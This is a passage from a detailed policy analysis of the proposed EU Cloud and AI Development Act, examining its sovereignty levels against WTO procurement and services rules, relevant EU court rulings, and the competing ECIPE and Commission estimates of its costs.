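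The Commission's ambitions give the prediction some support. Agence Europe reported that it wants European providers' share of the cloud market to double from about 15% to 30% by 2035. Levels 3 and 4 cannot achieve that, because they cover 10% of public demand, which is 14% of the market, and so would reserve only 1.4% of all cloud spending in the EU. Even if European companies won all of that spending and have none of it today, more than 13 of the 15 percentage points would have to come from customers who remain free to choose an American provider. The Commission is counting on data centres, research funding, joint purchasing and the example of public buyers to persuade those customers to choose European providers. If that failed, the Commission would have a reason to use its powers more widely. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, describes the Act as "squarely aimed"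 at the dominant position of US cloud companies in Europe.

In their November report for Open Future, Warso and Irion expect the Act to preserve the status quo and do little to build up European alternatives. They argue that the public-order threshold excludes about 70% of public activities from any assessment of foreign access or disruption. Those activities would get level 1, which the hyperscalers can already meet.

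Warso and Irion argue that the Act treats dependence on foreign companies as a problem of information security. An assessor asks how much harm would follow if one activity's data leaked or its service stopped. School timetables, library loans and parking permits would each be judged harmless. But a country that runs thousands of such services with the same foreign company depends on it heavily, and assessing one activity at a time can miss that. Article 29 only asks governments to consider using several providers, which Warso and Irion would make the default.

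They also warn that the framework could limit the level that public bodies may demand. A library could buy a level 3 service if it wanted, since such a service also meets the criteria for level 1. But it probably could not require level 3 in a tender, which would exclude American bidders, because the Act justifies that exclusion by public order and the government has decided that the library does not affect public order. A city council that now sets its own sovereignty conditions might lose some of its freedom to do so. Warso and Irion want to let such bodies choose higher levels, and to remove the public-order threshold or at least define it broadly. Either change would close more of the market to American companies than the Commission's proposal would.

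The 70% figure is the Commission's assumption about how governments will use the threshold, so it is not independent evidence. Since the Act doesn't define public order, a government that dislikes depending on American companies could put half of its activities on the list. But most governments have reasons to be cautious. Moving systems costs money, few services will have passed an audit at first, and the impact assessment warns against requiring services that do not yet exist. For the first few years, it seems more likely that most public buyers will keep their current arrangements, but that American companies will lose real business in defence, policing and justice.

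The longer-term prediction depends mainly on private customers. If governments moved half of their level 2 activities up to level 3 over several reviews, the reserved part would double to 20% of public demand, or about €9 billion in the central forecast. That would still be less than 3% of the whole market. Private customers account for 86% of demand, about €275 billion. If companies in the critical sectors made up only a fifth of that, and the Commission required level 3 for a tenth of what they buy, it would close another €5.5 billion to American-controlled providers, more than the public rules would reserve at the start. CCIA Europe's forecast is therefore plausible only if the Commission uses Article 31 extensively. Parliament and the national governments could prevent this by vetoing the Commission's delegated acts or by deleting the power before they adopt the bill.

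## Whether the rules would breach international trade commitments

A government may favour its own country's companies in public purchasing unless it has promised not to. The World Trade Organization (WTO) exempts procurement from the main rules against discrimination in its general agreements on goods and services, so governments make this promise in separate agreements. The EU's commitments come mostly from the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), which binds only the WTO members that have joined it. These include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, but not China or India. According to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2024), the agreement has opened contracts worth trillions of dollars a year to foreign competition.

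If a government complained about the Act, a WTO panel would first check whether the GPA covers the contracts in question, then whether the Act's rules breach the agreement's ban on discrimination. It would consider the EU's defence only if it found a breach. No panel has yet interpreted the GPA's public-order exception, so the best guidance comes from rulings on other agreements.

### Which cloud contracts the GPA covers

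The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA) relies on each party to list the public bodies it covers in a schedule, rather than defining them itself, as the journal article *The Definition of Covered Entities under the GPA* explains. In 2000 the United States lost a complaint about contracts for South Korea's Incheon airport because the body building the airport was not in Korea's schedule.

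The EU's schedule includes the Commission, the Council, the EU's diplomatic service and the member states' ministries. With some reservations, it also includes regional and local authorities and other public bodies, such as most public hospitals. The services it lists include "computer and related services", a heading from a 1991 United Nations classification. The classification predates cloud services, but the heading includes data processing and databases. The EU has argued in WTO talks that the heading extends to newer kinds of computing, so it would struggle to argue the opposite before a panel.

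A contract must also be large enough for the GPA to cover it. For 2026 and 2027, the threshold for services is €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for regional and local bodies. If a contract has no end date, the GPA multiplies the monthly payment by 48. An open-ended cloud subscription therefore meets the threshold at about €2,900 a month for a ministry and €4,500 a month for a city. Foreign companies have no GPA claim over smaller contracts, such as a village council's €40 website.

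The EU and the United States also negotiated coverage with each other, agreeing in a 1995 exchange of letters to amend both their schedules (*European Union MOU On Public Procurement*, 1995). The EU still denies American suppliers some access to contracts below central government, because many American states and most cities remain outside the agreement. An American provider therefore has a stronger claim against a justice ministry than against a town hall. These reservations do little to protect levels 3 and 4 from such claims, since those levels would apply mainly to ministries, courts and police forces. They might matter more in Germany, where the federal states run most of the courts and police.

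### Equal treatment, ownership and local content

Article IV of the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* requires each party to treat other parties' suppliers no less favourably than its own. It also bars a party from treating one locally established supplier worse than another "on the basis of the degree of foreign affiliation or ownership". The 1994 version of the agreement contained almost the same wording. The Irish subsidiary and the Dutch company from the earlier example are both locally established, but the Act would treat them differently because an American company owns one of them.

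The same article bans offsets, which the GPA defines as conditions or undertakings that encourage local development. Its examples include the use of domestic content, the licensing of technology and investment. Taken together, these provisions catch every part of the scheme that worries foreign providers:

| Rule in the Act | Effect on foreign suppliers | GPA obligation it appears to breach |
|---|---|---|
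| Level 1 | A company must be established in the EU to sell to any public body | Equal treatment of foreign suppliers |
| Level 2 | A foreign-controlled provider must prove that its owner cannot interfere | No worse treatment for foreign ownership |
| Levels 3 and 4 | A foreign-controlled provider cannot qualify, except at level 3 if the Commission approves its country | No worse treatment for foreign ownership |
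| Article 18 | Providers from some GPA countries can reach level 3 and those from others cannot | Equal treatment of suppliers from all GPA parties |
| EU added value | Tenders gain points for European technology and supply chains | No offsets |

The EU could contest the entry for level 2, because different treatment is not always worse treatment and the Dutch company also has to take precautions against its American software supplier. But only the Irish subsidiary has to prove that its owner is harmless, and the EU has already lost a similar argument before a WTO panel. The EU's gas market rules required extra security checks for pipeline operators under foreign control. In 2018 the panel, ruling on a complaint by Russia, found that these checks discriminated against foreign companies and rejected the EU's public-order defence. The EU's appeal is still pending.

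The Commission's main reply on ownership is that it is concerned with companies' exposure to foreign orders, not their nationality. This explains why the EU treats companies differently, so it belongs to the EU's defence. A panel would start with the wording of Annex II, which makes control by a third country or a foreign company the test.

The EU added value criterion is an even clearer breach. Article IV forbids a party to "seek, take account of, impose or enforce any offset", so a buyer breaks the rule by awarding even one point for European content, even if the criterion is "ancillary and not decisive", as the Act says. It is still a breach if foreign-owned companies can earn the points, because the ban depends on what the condition encourages, whoever the bidder is. The objective of giving 25% of cloud and AI procurement to innovative small companies is easier to defend, since a small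 Canadian company could count towards it.

Global Trade Alert (2026), a project that tracks trade measures around the world, reads the proposal similarly. It found four measures in the Act: a local content incentive, a grant in kind, a requirement to localise public procurement and a limit on access to it. It classed all four as "likely harmful" and none as liberalising. It says "likely" partly because the Act is still a proposal, since the grade also covers announced measures that would almost certainly discriminate if they took effect. The classification concerns foreign companies' commercial interests, so it supports the claim that the rules discriminate. Global Trade Alert does not assess whether the measures are lawful, and a discriminatory measure may still be lawful under an exception.

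### What the public-order exception requires

In recital 64, the Commission reserves the EU's right to restrict access under Article III:2(a) of the GPA, which allows measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". Under the provision's introductory words, such measures must not amount to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between parties "where the same conditions prevail" or to a disguised restriction on trade.

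The WTO's leading case on public order, *US–Gambling*, concerned a nearly identical exception in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online betting industry, complained about American laws against remote gambling. The United States said it needed them to prevent organised crime, money laundering and gambling by children. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, judged the defence in three steps:

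1. It weighed the importance of the interest and the measure's contribution to protecting it against the restriction on trade.
2. It asked whether the United States had a less restrictive alternative that was reasonably available and would protect the interest equally well. The complaining country has to propose one.
3. It checked whether the United States applied the measure even-handedly.

The American laws passed the first two steps but failed the third. Another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to domestic and foreign companies.

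One part of the ruling helps the EU. The panel had faulted the United States for not negotiating with Antigua before imposing its ban. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because negotiations might fail and so do not count as an alternative measure. The United States therefore could not defeat the proposed EU Act merely by arguing that the EU should first have concluded a data-sharing agreement under the US CLOUD Act.

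The meaning of "public order" is less certain. In GATS, a footnote limits the exception to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to "one of the fundamental interests of society". The GPA has no such footnote, so the EU might argue for a looser meaning, but a panel would probably look to GATS for guidance. A shutdown of the courts could meet that standard, as could a foreign agency obtaining police records. The Commission uses the term much more broadly in recitals 49 and 50, where it includes economic security and the harm that monopoly prices do to public finances. Overpaying for software, though a real cost, is hard to describe as a threat to a fundamental interest of society.

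Peter Van den Bossche, a former member of the Appellate Body, doubts that even cybersecurity fits the exceptions. His *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026) examines a related bill that would ban "high-risk suppliers" from designated countries in 18 critical sectors. He writes that none of the permitted grounds appears relevant and that the EU would struggle to prove the bans necessary. The cloud proposal is easier to defend on necessity, because it would exclude companies only from purchases by public bodies with sensitive activities, not from whole sectors. His doubt about the grounds still applies, so the EU would have to show how a data leak or an interrupted service threatens public order, and could not rely on cybersecurity as an aim in itself.

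### How each rule would fare

Level 1 restricts trade least but is awkward to justify. Article 30 assigns it to public bodies whose activities a government has not identified as contributing to public order, yet the EU would have to defend it as a public-order measure. Recital 64 justifies it on the ground that the whole public sector needs a minimum of protection against foreign access and disruption. Warso and Irion's point about accumulated dependence would support this, but the Act does not measure that dependence. Contract terms and a legal representative in the EU might protect a library's catalogue just as well as a European establishment does.

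A complaint about level 1 is still unlikely. The hyperscalers have European subsidiaries and can already meet its criteria. Level 1 would hurt smaller foreign companies, such as a Canadian software maker that sells from Toronto, and governments seldom start WTO cases for them. The separate ban on early reports of software flaws is easier to justify because it addresses one specific danger. It would mainly affect Chinese companies, and China has no rights under the GPA.

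**Level 2** is the most likely to survive a challenge. Its criteria directly address foreign access, disruption and sanctions, and a foreign-controlled company is allowed to prove that it has dealt with them, which keeps the restriction on trade fairly small. The EU's position would be weaker if auditors made this impossible to prove, for example by applying Annex III's wording on encrypted data literally. The United States could propose a less restrictive alternative, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. The EU would then have to explain what those keys don't protect against, and could point to the risk that someone shuts the service down.

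The complainant's best argument against level 3 comes from the Act. If a provider at level 2 has already proved that no foreign government can read the data or stop the service, an American lawyer would ask what excluding its owner adds. The EU could answer that an alternative must achieve the level of protection the EU has chosen, and WTO rulings let governments choose a very high one. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the Appellate Body accepted a French ban because "controlled use" of the material left some risk. The Commission could similarly argue that technical safeguards leave a risk that only a change of owner removes, and it could cite recital 48. But that recital dismisses the hyperscalers' sovereign services, which is hard to reconcile with their access to level 2.

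The most consistent explanation is that level 2 tolerates a small remaining risk and level 3 doesn't. A panel could accept this for witness protection files or military planning, but it would be less convincing if governments assigned level 3 to ordinary work.

The EU would also have to show that it acts even-handedly, as the United States failed to do over horse racing. A complainant would point out that European providers such as OVHcloud can reach level 3 by separating themselves from their foreign subsidiaries, an option that American-owned competitors lack. The EU would reply that a foreign government has more power over a parent company than over a subsidiary. That argument is strong for a European company with a small American office, but weaker for one that earns much of its income in the United States.

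Article 30's exception for cases without a suitable alternative creates a similar difficulty. Propp gives the example of France's Health Data Hub, a store of French residents' health records. In 2023 France's data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could run it, although France has since decided to move it to a French provider. The exception helps the EU by making the rule less restrictive, but it also suggests that governments can accept the risk when they want the service enough.

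Uneven application by member states could also make the rules harder to defend. CCIA Europe (2026) predicts "fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways". The WTO holds the EU responsible for its member states' measures. If Spain required level 3 for tax records and the Netherlands accepted level 2 for the same kind of data, a complainant could cite the Dutch decision as proof that a less restrictive option works. The Commission's common methodology and its power to correct a government's choice would therefore help the EU defend the rules.

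Level 4 protects the most sensitive activities, so the EU's interest would weigh more heavily there than at any other level. The level's rule on software is harder to defend than its rule on ownership. A provider may not use a software component whose development a foreign company controls, even if the provider has the source code and can run the component without any connection to its maker. The Act places no such limit on American processors, and a panel might ask why the EU accepts foreign chips but not foreign code. Europe has no adequate substitute for the chips, which explains the difference in treatment but doesn't show that the chips pose less risk.

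Article 18 is the part of the ownership rules most likely to fail. It treats GPA parties differently, so the EU would have to show that the differences follow from its public-order aim. In a 2014 case about the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, but objected to the way the EU applied an exception for Inuit hunters. It examined whether the reason for the discrimination was related to the aim of the ban. Article 18's conditions on data access and forced disruption would pass that test. The conditions requiring an open cloud market and equivalent access to public contracts would probably fail, because they are unrelated to security.

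The GPA also requires parties to grant equal treatment "immediately and unconditionally". The EU already bargained for access to its partners' contracts when it negotiated the schedules, and Article 18 would in effect require those partners to make further concessions. Deleting the two market conditions would make the article much easier to defend without weakening its security test.

The defence hardly fits the EU added value criterion. Article 32 does not mention public order, and it applies to innovative cloud services and AI systems no matter how harmless their use. The Commission could cite the passages on security of supply, but awarding a point for using the results of EU-funded research does not protect anyone from a foreign order. This criterion is the Act's clearest breach of trade commitments unless Parliament and the national governments exempt contracts that the GPA covers.

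A complainant would also call the whole scheme a disguised restriction on trade. Article 1 lists the competitiveness of Europe's cloud and AI industry as the first general objective, and the Commission's financial statement lists a larger market share for European providers as a specific objective. Propp quotes a senior official who celebrated the launch as "Tech Liberation Day!" Such evidence would embarrass the EU but wouldn't settle the case. A measure may benefit domestic companies and still be necessary, and panels give more weight to how a measure works than to what officials say about it. Article 1 also describes the resilience objective as separate from the industrial one, perhaps deliberately. That separation is credible for levels 2 and 3, whose criteria concern control and access, but not for EU added value, which directly pursues the industrial aim.

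Much of the published commentary does not include this legal analysis. Propp thinks the Commission designed the four levels partly to head off American objections, since they resemble the US government's own FedRAMP scheme, but he does not test them against the GPA. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* calls for rules that strengthen security without weakening competition or global integration, a goal similar in spirit to the necessity test. Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) criticised the plans before publication, saying they would let governments choose domestic firms over foreign competitors, according to ICLE's *Dirk Auer Quoted in Brussels Signal on EU Cloud Procurement Rules*. The most developed legal defence is the Commission's own argument, in recital 52, that case-by-case risk assessment keeps the restrictions proportionate. This is a good argument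 for the levels, but it does not cover the added-value criterion, which involves no risk assessment.

### Why the Commission did not rely on national security

Another GPA exception, Article III:1, would be much easier to satisfy. It lets a party take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms or makes purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". The words "it considers" leave most of the judgement to the government. The even-handedness conditions do not apply, so the EU would not have to explain why it treats Japan better than the United States.

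That freedom has limits. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over the transit of goods, a WTO panel ruled on similar words in the goods agreement, holding that a government must act in good faith and that panels may check whether the required circumstances exist. Under the GPA, a panel could therefore ask whether a purchase is indispensable for national security. A cloud for military logistics would easily meet that test, and one for police intelligence probably would. A hospital's appointment system or a water company's billing would not, although the Act would let governments put such activities at level 2 or above.

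The public order exception covers more activities than the essential security exception but requires more proof. The Commission probably had constitutional reasons for choosing it too, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, while the Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and industrial policy. Saying that American ownership threatens Europe's essential security would also have been a strong claim to make about an ally.

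The choice does not bind individual governments for their own purchases. If the United States challenged a French defence contract at level 4, the EU could invoke national security for that contract and public order for the rest. Separating the two would be more convincing than treating all contracts at levels 3 and 4 alike, but it would expose the less sensitive contracts to the stricter public order test.

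### Rules for private buyers

The GPA applies only to public purchasing. If the Commission used Article 31 to make banks or energy companies change their cloud providers, any dispute would fall under GATS instead. Article XIII:1 of GATS exempts services bought for governmental purposes from the agreement's main obligations, but that exemption would not cover a commercial bank buying cloud services for its own use.

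The book chapter *Data-Driven Platform as Service* explains that GATS has two kinds of obligation. Most-favoured-nation treatment, which forbids a WTO member from favouring one foreign country over another, applies to services in general. Market access and national treatment, the duty to treat foreign suppliers at least as well as domestic ones, apply only in sectors a member has listed. The EU has listed computer services with few restrictions, so a rule that barred American-controlled providers from hosting payment systems would probably breach national treatment. If Article 18 barred those providers but admitted Japanese ones, it would also breach most-favoured-nation treatment.

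Every WTO member could bring such a case, including China and India. No size threshold would apply, nor would the EU's reservations against American suppliers. The EU could invoke the public-order exception, but a footnote limits it to serious threats. The security exception would be narrower than in the GPA. Outside military supplies and nuclear materials, it applies only in war or another "emergency in international relations". Van den Bossche concludes from earlier rulings that political or economic differences are not such an emergency, so the EU's disputes with the US over sanctions would probably not qualify.

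GATS binds only governments, so it does not apply to a bank that copies public buyers by choice. It is less clear whether it covers Commission guidance under Article 31. In a 1998 dispute over the Japanese market for photographic film, a panel accepted that non-binding guidance can count as a government measure if companies have strong enough reasons to follow it. The EU would run little risk if the Commission only suggested questions for a bank to ask, but the guidance might be open to challenge if the Commission told regulated banks to prefer European-owned providers.

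### Bidders from countries outside the GPA

Companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU have very little protection in EU law. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against Kolin, a Turkish construction company that had lost a bid for a Croatian railway contract. It held that companies from these countries cannot claim equal treatment under the EU's procurement rules. Each public buyer may decide whether to admit them and may treat their bids less favourably. In March 2025 the court applied the same reasoning in *Qingdao*, where Romania had excluded a bidding group led by a Chinese train manufacturer.

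An Indian cloud company bidding from Bangalore therefore already has no enforceable right to equal treatment, and under the Act it would lose only the chance that a buyer might choose to admit it. A Japanese company bidding for a contract that the GPA covers could still demand equal treatment. An American company is probably in the same position as the Indian one where the EU's reservations exclude the contract from the GPA.

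Both judgments also held that only the EU may make general rules about access for companies from these countries, so a member state may not pass its own law to exclude them. This supports the Commission's case for a single regulation. But the court treated such rules as part of trade policy, which has its own article in the EU treaties, while the Commission based the Act on its powers over the internal market and industry. An opponent could argue that Article 18, under which access is decided country by country, also needs the trade article as a legal basis. The Commission could answer that the Act's main purpose is not trade, and that every provider must be established in the EU anyway.

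*Kolin* does not settle the Irish subsidiary's position, because EU law treats a company formed in Ireland as Irish whoever owns it. In *Xella*, a 2023 case about Hungary's rules on foreign investment, the court protected a Hungarian company whose ultimate parent was in Bermuda. Hungary had blocked the company from buying a gravel quarry because it wanted to secure the supply of building materials. The court allowed such restrictions only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and a gravel shortage did not meet that test. Protecting court files is far more likely to meet it. The court also gives EU legislators more freedom than it gives national governments, so *Xella* would help the subsidiary most against the weakest parts of the Act. A Chinese-owned company established in Ireland could use the same argument, even though China cannot complain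 to the WTO about public contracts.

### Remedies without a WTO appeal body

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. This would work against American companies if the United States won before a panel, because the EU could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

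Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom have a better route to a binding result because, like the EU, they belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which WTO members agree to use arbitrators for appeals. China belongs too, so Van den Bossche expects any dispute between China and the EU to reach a binding result. The United States has not joined. It could ask the EU to accept arbitration for a single case, but the EU would not have to agree.

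A binding ruling would not guarantee access either. WTO rulings apply only to the future, and a government that ignores one faces retaliation by the winner. The United States did not change its laws after losing to Antigua. A country that wins a case under the GPA may retaliate only by suspending its own obligations under that agreement. The United States could therefore lawfully close some federal contracts to European companies, but could not use a GPA ruling to justify tariffs on European cars. It might also retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

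Some partners could bring disputes outside the WTO, because the EU's trade agreements with Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom contain procurement chapters and their own arbitration. The British agreement also protects British-owned companies established in the EU when they bid for contracts that the GPA does not cover, subject to similar exceptions. A British-owned provider could therefore have a claim over a small contract where an American-owned one had none.

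Companies cannot sue at the WTO, but they can challenge a contract award in a national court or review body, which can suspend the award. EU law gives a losing bidder at least ten days to bring a challenge before the buyer signs. If the Irish subsidiary argued that the Act itself was invalid, only the Court of Justice could decide, which would probably take more than a year. The subsidiary could invoke EU law directly but usually not the GPA, because that court has long refused to strike down EU legislation for breaching WTO agreements.

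The GPA could still affect the result, since EU courts interpret legislation in line with international agreements where the wording allows. The general procurement directive also requires buyers to treat suppliers from GPA countries equally. A judge might therefore interpret a vague term in the Act, such as "ancillary" in the rule on EU added value, in the subsidiary's favour. The ban on foreign control at level 3 is too explicit to be interpreted that way.

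The EU could also lawfully withdraw its commitment. Under Article XIX of the GPA, it could propose to remove some cloud contracts from its schedule and offer other access in return. Partners that found the offer inadequate could withdraw equivalent access of their own. Unlike successfully invoking the public-order exception, this would require the EU to give something up. The Commission has not proposed such a withdrawal.

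## What excluding foreign providers would cost

Restricting foreign providers would also cost European users money. Public bodies would have to move some of their systems and might pay more for the replacements. CCIA Europe puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years and says the Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion. Much of the gap comes from CCIA Europe's assumption that the Commission would extend the rules to private companies.

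### The €115 billion estimate

The larger figure comes from *The Real-World Economic Impact of the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank. CCIA Europe paid for the study and publicised it on 13 October 2026, while the EU's digital ministers were meeting in Ireland. The association's members include Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta, Intel and Cloudflare, and some of them would lose sales under the Act.

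ECIPE modelled three scenarios for 2027 to 2036, with costs of €35.6 billion, €115 billion and €233 billion. The scenarios differ in how many workloads (systems that run in the cloud, such as a payroll database) need levels 3 and 4, and in how far the rules reach into private companies, according to *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe’s Digital Independence* (Rudra, 2026). ECIPE presents none of them as a forecast.

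The middle scenario puts 20% of the affected workloads at levels 3 and 4. It also assumes that the Commission uses Article 31 to apply the rules to a quarter of cloud use in essential private sectors, such as energy and banking. Public bodies would then pay €33.3 billion and companies about €80 billion. The total consists of these costs:

| Type of cost | Share of total | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
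| Moving to new providers and rewriting software | 69% | €79 billion |
| Higher cloud prices | 30% | €35 billion |
| Postponed digital projects | 2% | €2 billion |

This comes to €548 for each person in the EU's workforce over the ten years, or about €55 a year. Public bodies account for €159 of that, or about €16 a year.

The average cost varies widely between countries, at €396 in Germany, €905 in Denmark and €1,711 in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's figure is inflated because ECIPE's workforce count leaves out cross-border commuters, who hold almost half of the country's jobs. Including them would lower it to roughly €1,000. The model estimates lower costs for Germany, France, Spain and Italy because they already apply national cloud rules to some government bodies, so the Act would change less there. The Commission expects other governments to adopt such rules even without the Act. If it is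 right, they would bear part of the estimated cost anyway.

CCIA Europe draws stronger conclusions than ECIPE does. Peters (2026) writes in the association's press release, *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, that the Act would fall disproportionately on highly digitised countries, whereas ECIPE cautions against attributing the differences to any one cause. Peters also calls the middle scenario "conservative", although the narrow one costs less than a third as much. Mitchell Rutledge, a policy manager at CCIA Europe, goes further, calling the costs to private companies "not hypothetical but inevitable", but those costs depend on a delegated act that the Commission may never adopt and that Parliament or the Council could veto.

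### The Commission's estimate and its reviewers

In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that moving public systems to other providers would cost between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030, according to Agence Europe. This excludes the cost of the federated platform through which public bodies would share computing capacity. The Commission expects the economic benefits to exceed these costs.

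The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own review body, examined three versions and rejected the first two. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) includes all three verdicts.

The Commission submitted the first version in December 2025. The Board found that it did not establish why European providers had lost ground, clearly define a "sovereign" service or properly account for the cost of adjusting to the rules. The Board called the benefit-to-cost ratios "not plausible". It also asked why small European providers would run their data centres so much more efficiently than the hyperscalers, since some of the environmental benefits depended on that claim.

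The second version, submitted on 25 February 2026, still left out some transition costs and appeared to overstate the benefits. The Board objected that the results depended largely on a few assumptions, including European providers' future market share and the extra price of a sovereign service, and that the Commission acknowledged choosing some of them arbitrarily. The Board also wanted to know how long European companies would take to offer equivalent services, what that would cost, and how much of the cost they would pass on to customers. It concluded that the report "does not adequately inform the decision-making".

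A second negative opinion is normally final, and the department in charge needs political guidance on whether it may continue. The department submitted a third version on 30 April, and the Board gave it a positive opinion. But the Board still had a complaint about the migration costs, which appeared in a box and an annex. It wanted them, with their uncertainties, included in the main report's total and in the summary table.

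The opinions therefore give CCIA Europe some support from a body that doesn't sell cloud services. The Board said three times that the cost of changing providers needed more attention. But it did not say that the true cost was close to ECIPE's figure, and its harshest criticism was of drafts that the Commission later revised.

### Comparing the two estimates

CCIA Europe compares a total for public bodies and private companies with a Commission figure that, according to Peters, leaves the effect on private companies out entirely. The two also assume different amounts of work at the upper levels. The European Commission assumes that 10% of public needs require level 3 or 4, half of ECIPE's share. Adjusting ECIPE's middle scenario for both differences gives:

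1. Public bodies and private companies, with 20% of workloads at levels 3 and 4: €115 billion.
2. Public bodies only, with 20% at levels 3 and 4: €33.3 billion.
3. Public bodies only, with 10% at levels 3 and 4: about €16.7 billion.

The result is slightly below the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. The assumption about Article 31 affects it most, because leaving out private companies divides the total by about 3.5, while halving the share of workloads halves it.

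The last step is rough because it assumes that costs fall in proportion to the share of workloads at the upper levels. Some costs, such as that of meeting level 2, would not. ECIPE's narrow scenario still comes to €35.6 billion, which suggests either that it too includes some private companies or that costs fall more slowly than the share.

The close match may also be partly coincidence. Peters does not state which years or measures the €18 billion covers, and the estimates for migration alone are still far apart. If moving and rewriting make up 69% of ECIPE's public costs, as they do of its total, they come to about €23 billion, or €11.5 billion after halving. The halved figure is nearly three times the top of the Commission's range and more than 18 times the bottom.

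Averaged over the roughly 6,400 contracting authorities in the most critical sectors, the Commission's range is €97,000 to €625,000 per authority, and ECIPE's adjusted figure is €1.8 million. A large hospital could easily spend more than that on replacing its patient records system, while a small court might need far less than the Commission's lower figure.

ECIPE's estimate for private companies is hard to reconcile with the Commission's forecast. Peters writes that essential companies spend roughly 15 times as much on the cloud as public buyers. But in the Commission's forecast the public sector accounts for 14% of demand, so all private customers spend only about six times as much. ECIPE may have measured public spending more narrowly, for example by counting only published contracts. If so, its estimate of the cost to public bodies is too low. If it instead overestimated companies' spending,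 the cost to them would be at most about €33 billion, not €80 billion.

The Commission can't disregard private companies, however, because it expects regulated ones to follow public buyers' example. A bank that changes provider for this reason has to pay for the move even if Article 31 doesn't require it. If the Commission counts the resulting shift to European providers as a benefit of the Act, it should count the bank's expenses as a cost.

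### Why the cost of moving is so uncertain

The cost of switching providers depends on how the customer built its system. A virtual machine can run on almost any provider's servers, so moving it mostly means copying data and testing. A program that relies on one hyperscaler's database, login system and AI tools won't work elsewhere until engineers replace each of those parts. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act will abolish the fees that providers charge customers for leaving, but customers will still have to pay for the engineering work.

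The real cost could be lower than a simple estimate. According to the Commission, most public systems still run on the authorities' own premises. A ministry that moves such a system to the cloud has to pay for a migration anyway, so the Act adds only the extra cost of a European provider. An authority can also save money by waiting to migrate until an old system needs replacing, although the 12-month migration deadline would often prevent that.

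Level 3 also allows American technology under European control. A ministry that left Microsoft's cloud for Bleu, the French company that runs Microsoft's software independently, could keep much of its software unchanged. The Commission assigns 9% of public needs to level 3 and 1% to level 4, so most of the affected systems could in principle move this way. An estimate that assumed extensive rewriting for all of them would be too high. The saving depends on other countries having a company like Bleu, which might charge more than Microsoft does.

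The other main cost is higher prices, which would continue after 2036. A European provider with few rivals at level 4 could charge a government far more than it could in an open tender. According to Rudra, ECIPE expects smaller countries with few qualified providers to buy from larger EU countries at higher prices. More companies might qualify and bring prices down, but each would first have to pay for audits and perhaps rebuild its service.

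If the rules mostly preserve the status quo, as Warso and Irion expect, few systems will move and the costs will be closer to the Commission's lower figure. Governments will still have to carry out the assessments and providers pay for audits, but governments will gain little extra independence.

### Interests and benefits

Some of the press treated the industry estimate as self-serving. The headline of Hale (2026), *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions*, adds "but then they would say that". The sponsor's interest is a good reason to check the assumptions, but it does not make them wrong. ECIPE describes the study as independent and discloses the narrow scenario that the sponsor's press release leaves out.

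The Commission is not a neutral source either, since it wants Parliament and the national governments to adopt its bill. Some of its evidence comes from the *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which the consultancy Technopolis and five other organisations carried out at its request. It published the study on 11 August, more than two months after the bill.

A more serious limitation of ECIPE's estimate is that it puts no value on better security or resilience. ECIPE acknowledges that the study is not a full cost-benefit analysis, and it therefore does not show whether the protection is worth a possible cost of €115 billion.

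Suppose that losing access to foreign clouds would do €330 billion of damage to the public services the Act covers, a little under 2% of the EU's annual output, and that the Act would prevent all of it. Spending €33.3 billion would then be worthwhile if such a loss had at least a 10% chance of happening within the ten years. At €4 billion, the top of the Commission's range for migration, a 1.2% chance would be enough. Nobody knows the real probability, and the Act would prevent only part of the damage, since a ministry on a European cloud may still depend on American chips and software updates. But the calculation shows that cost alone does not determine whether the policy is wise.

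How to count the Act's benefits depends on its purpose. CER's *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) distinguishes a security rationale from one it calls "more French". Presenting the Act as a security measure, like the EU's restrictions on Chinese suppliers, reduces tension with the United States and reassures governments that dislike protectionism. Under the security rationale, the extra cost resembles an insurance premium. If the aim is to make Europe richer, the Commission has to show that European cloud companies would gain more than their customers lose.

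### Users' costs and providers' lost sales

The cost to European users differs from the loss to foreign providers, and one can be large while the other is small. Suppose the justice ministry pays the Irish subsidiary of an American hyperscaler €8 million to host its court files. The files then need level 3, so the ministry spends €3 million rewriting software and moves them to the Dutch company, which charges €10 million. The ministry is €5 million worse off. The subsidiary loses €8 million in sales, but its profit falls by less because it no longer pays to provide the service.

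The Dutch company gains €10 million in sales, so for Europe as a whole, some of the ministry's extra €2 million in hosting fees is only a transfer from taxpayers to a European company. The rest may pay for less efficient data centres, which is a real cost. The €3 million for rewriting is also a real cost, even if European engineers earn it, because they could have built something new in that time. Some of the €35 billion that ECIPE attributes to higher prices would likewise become profits for European companies.

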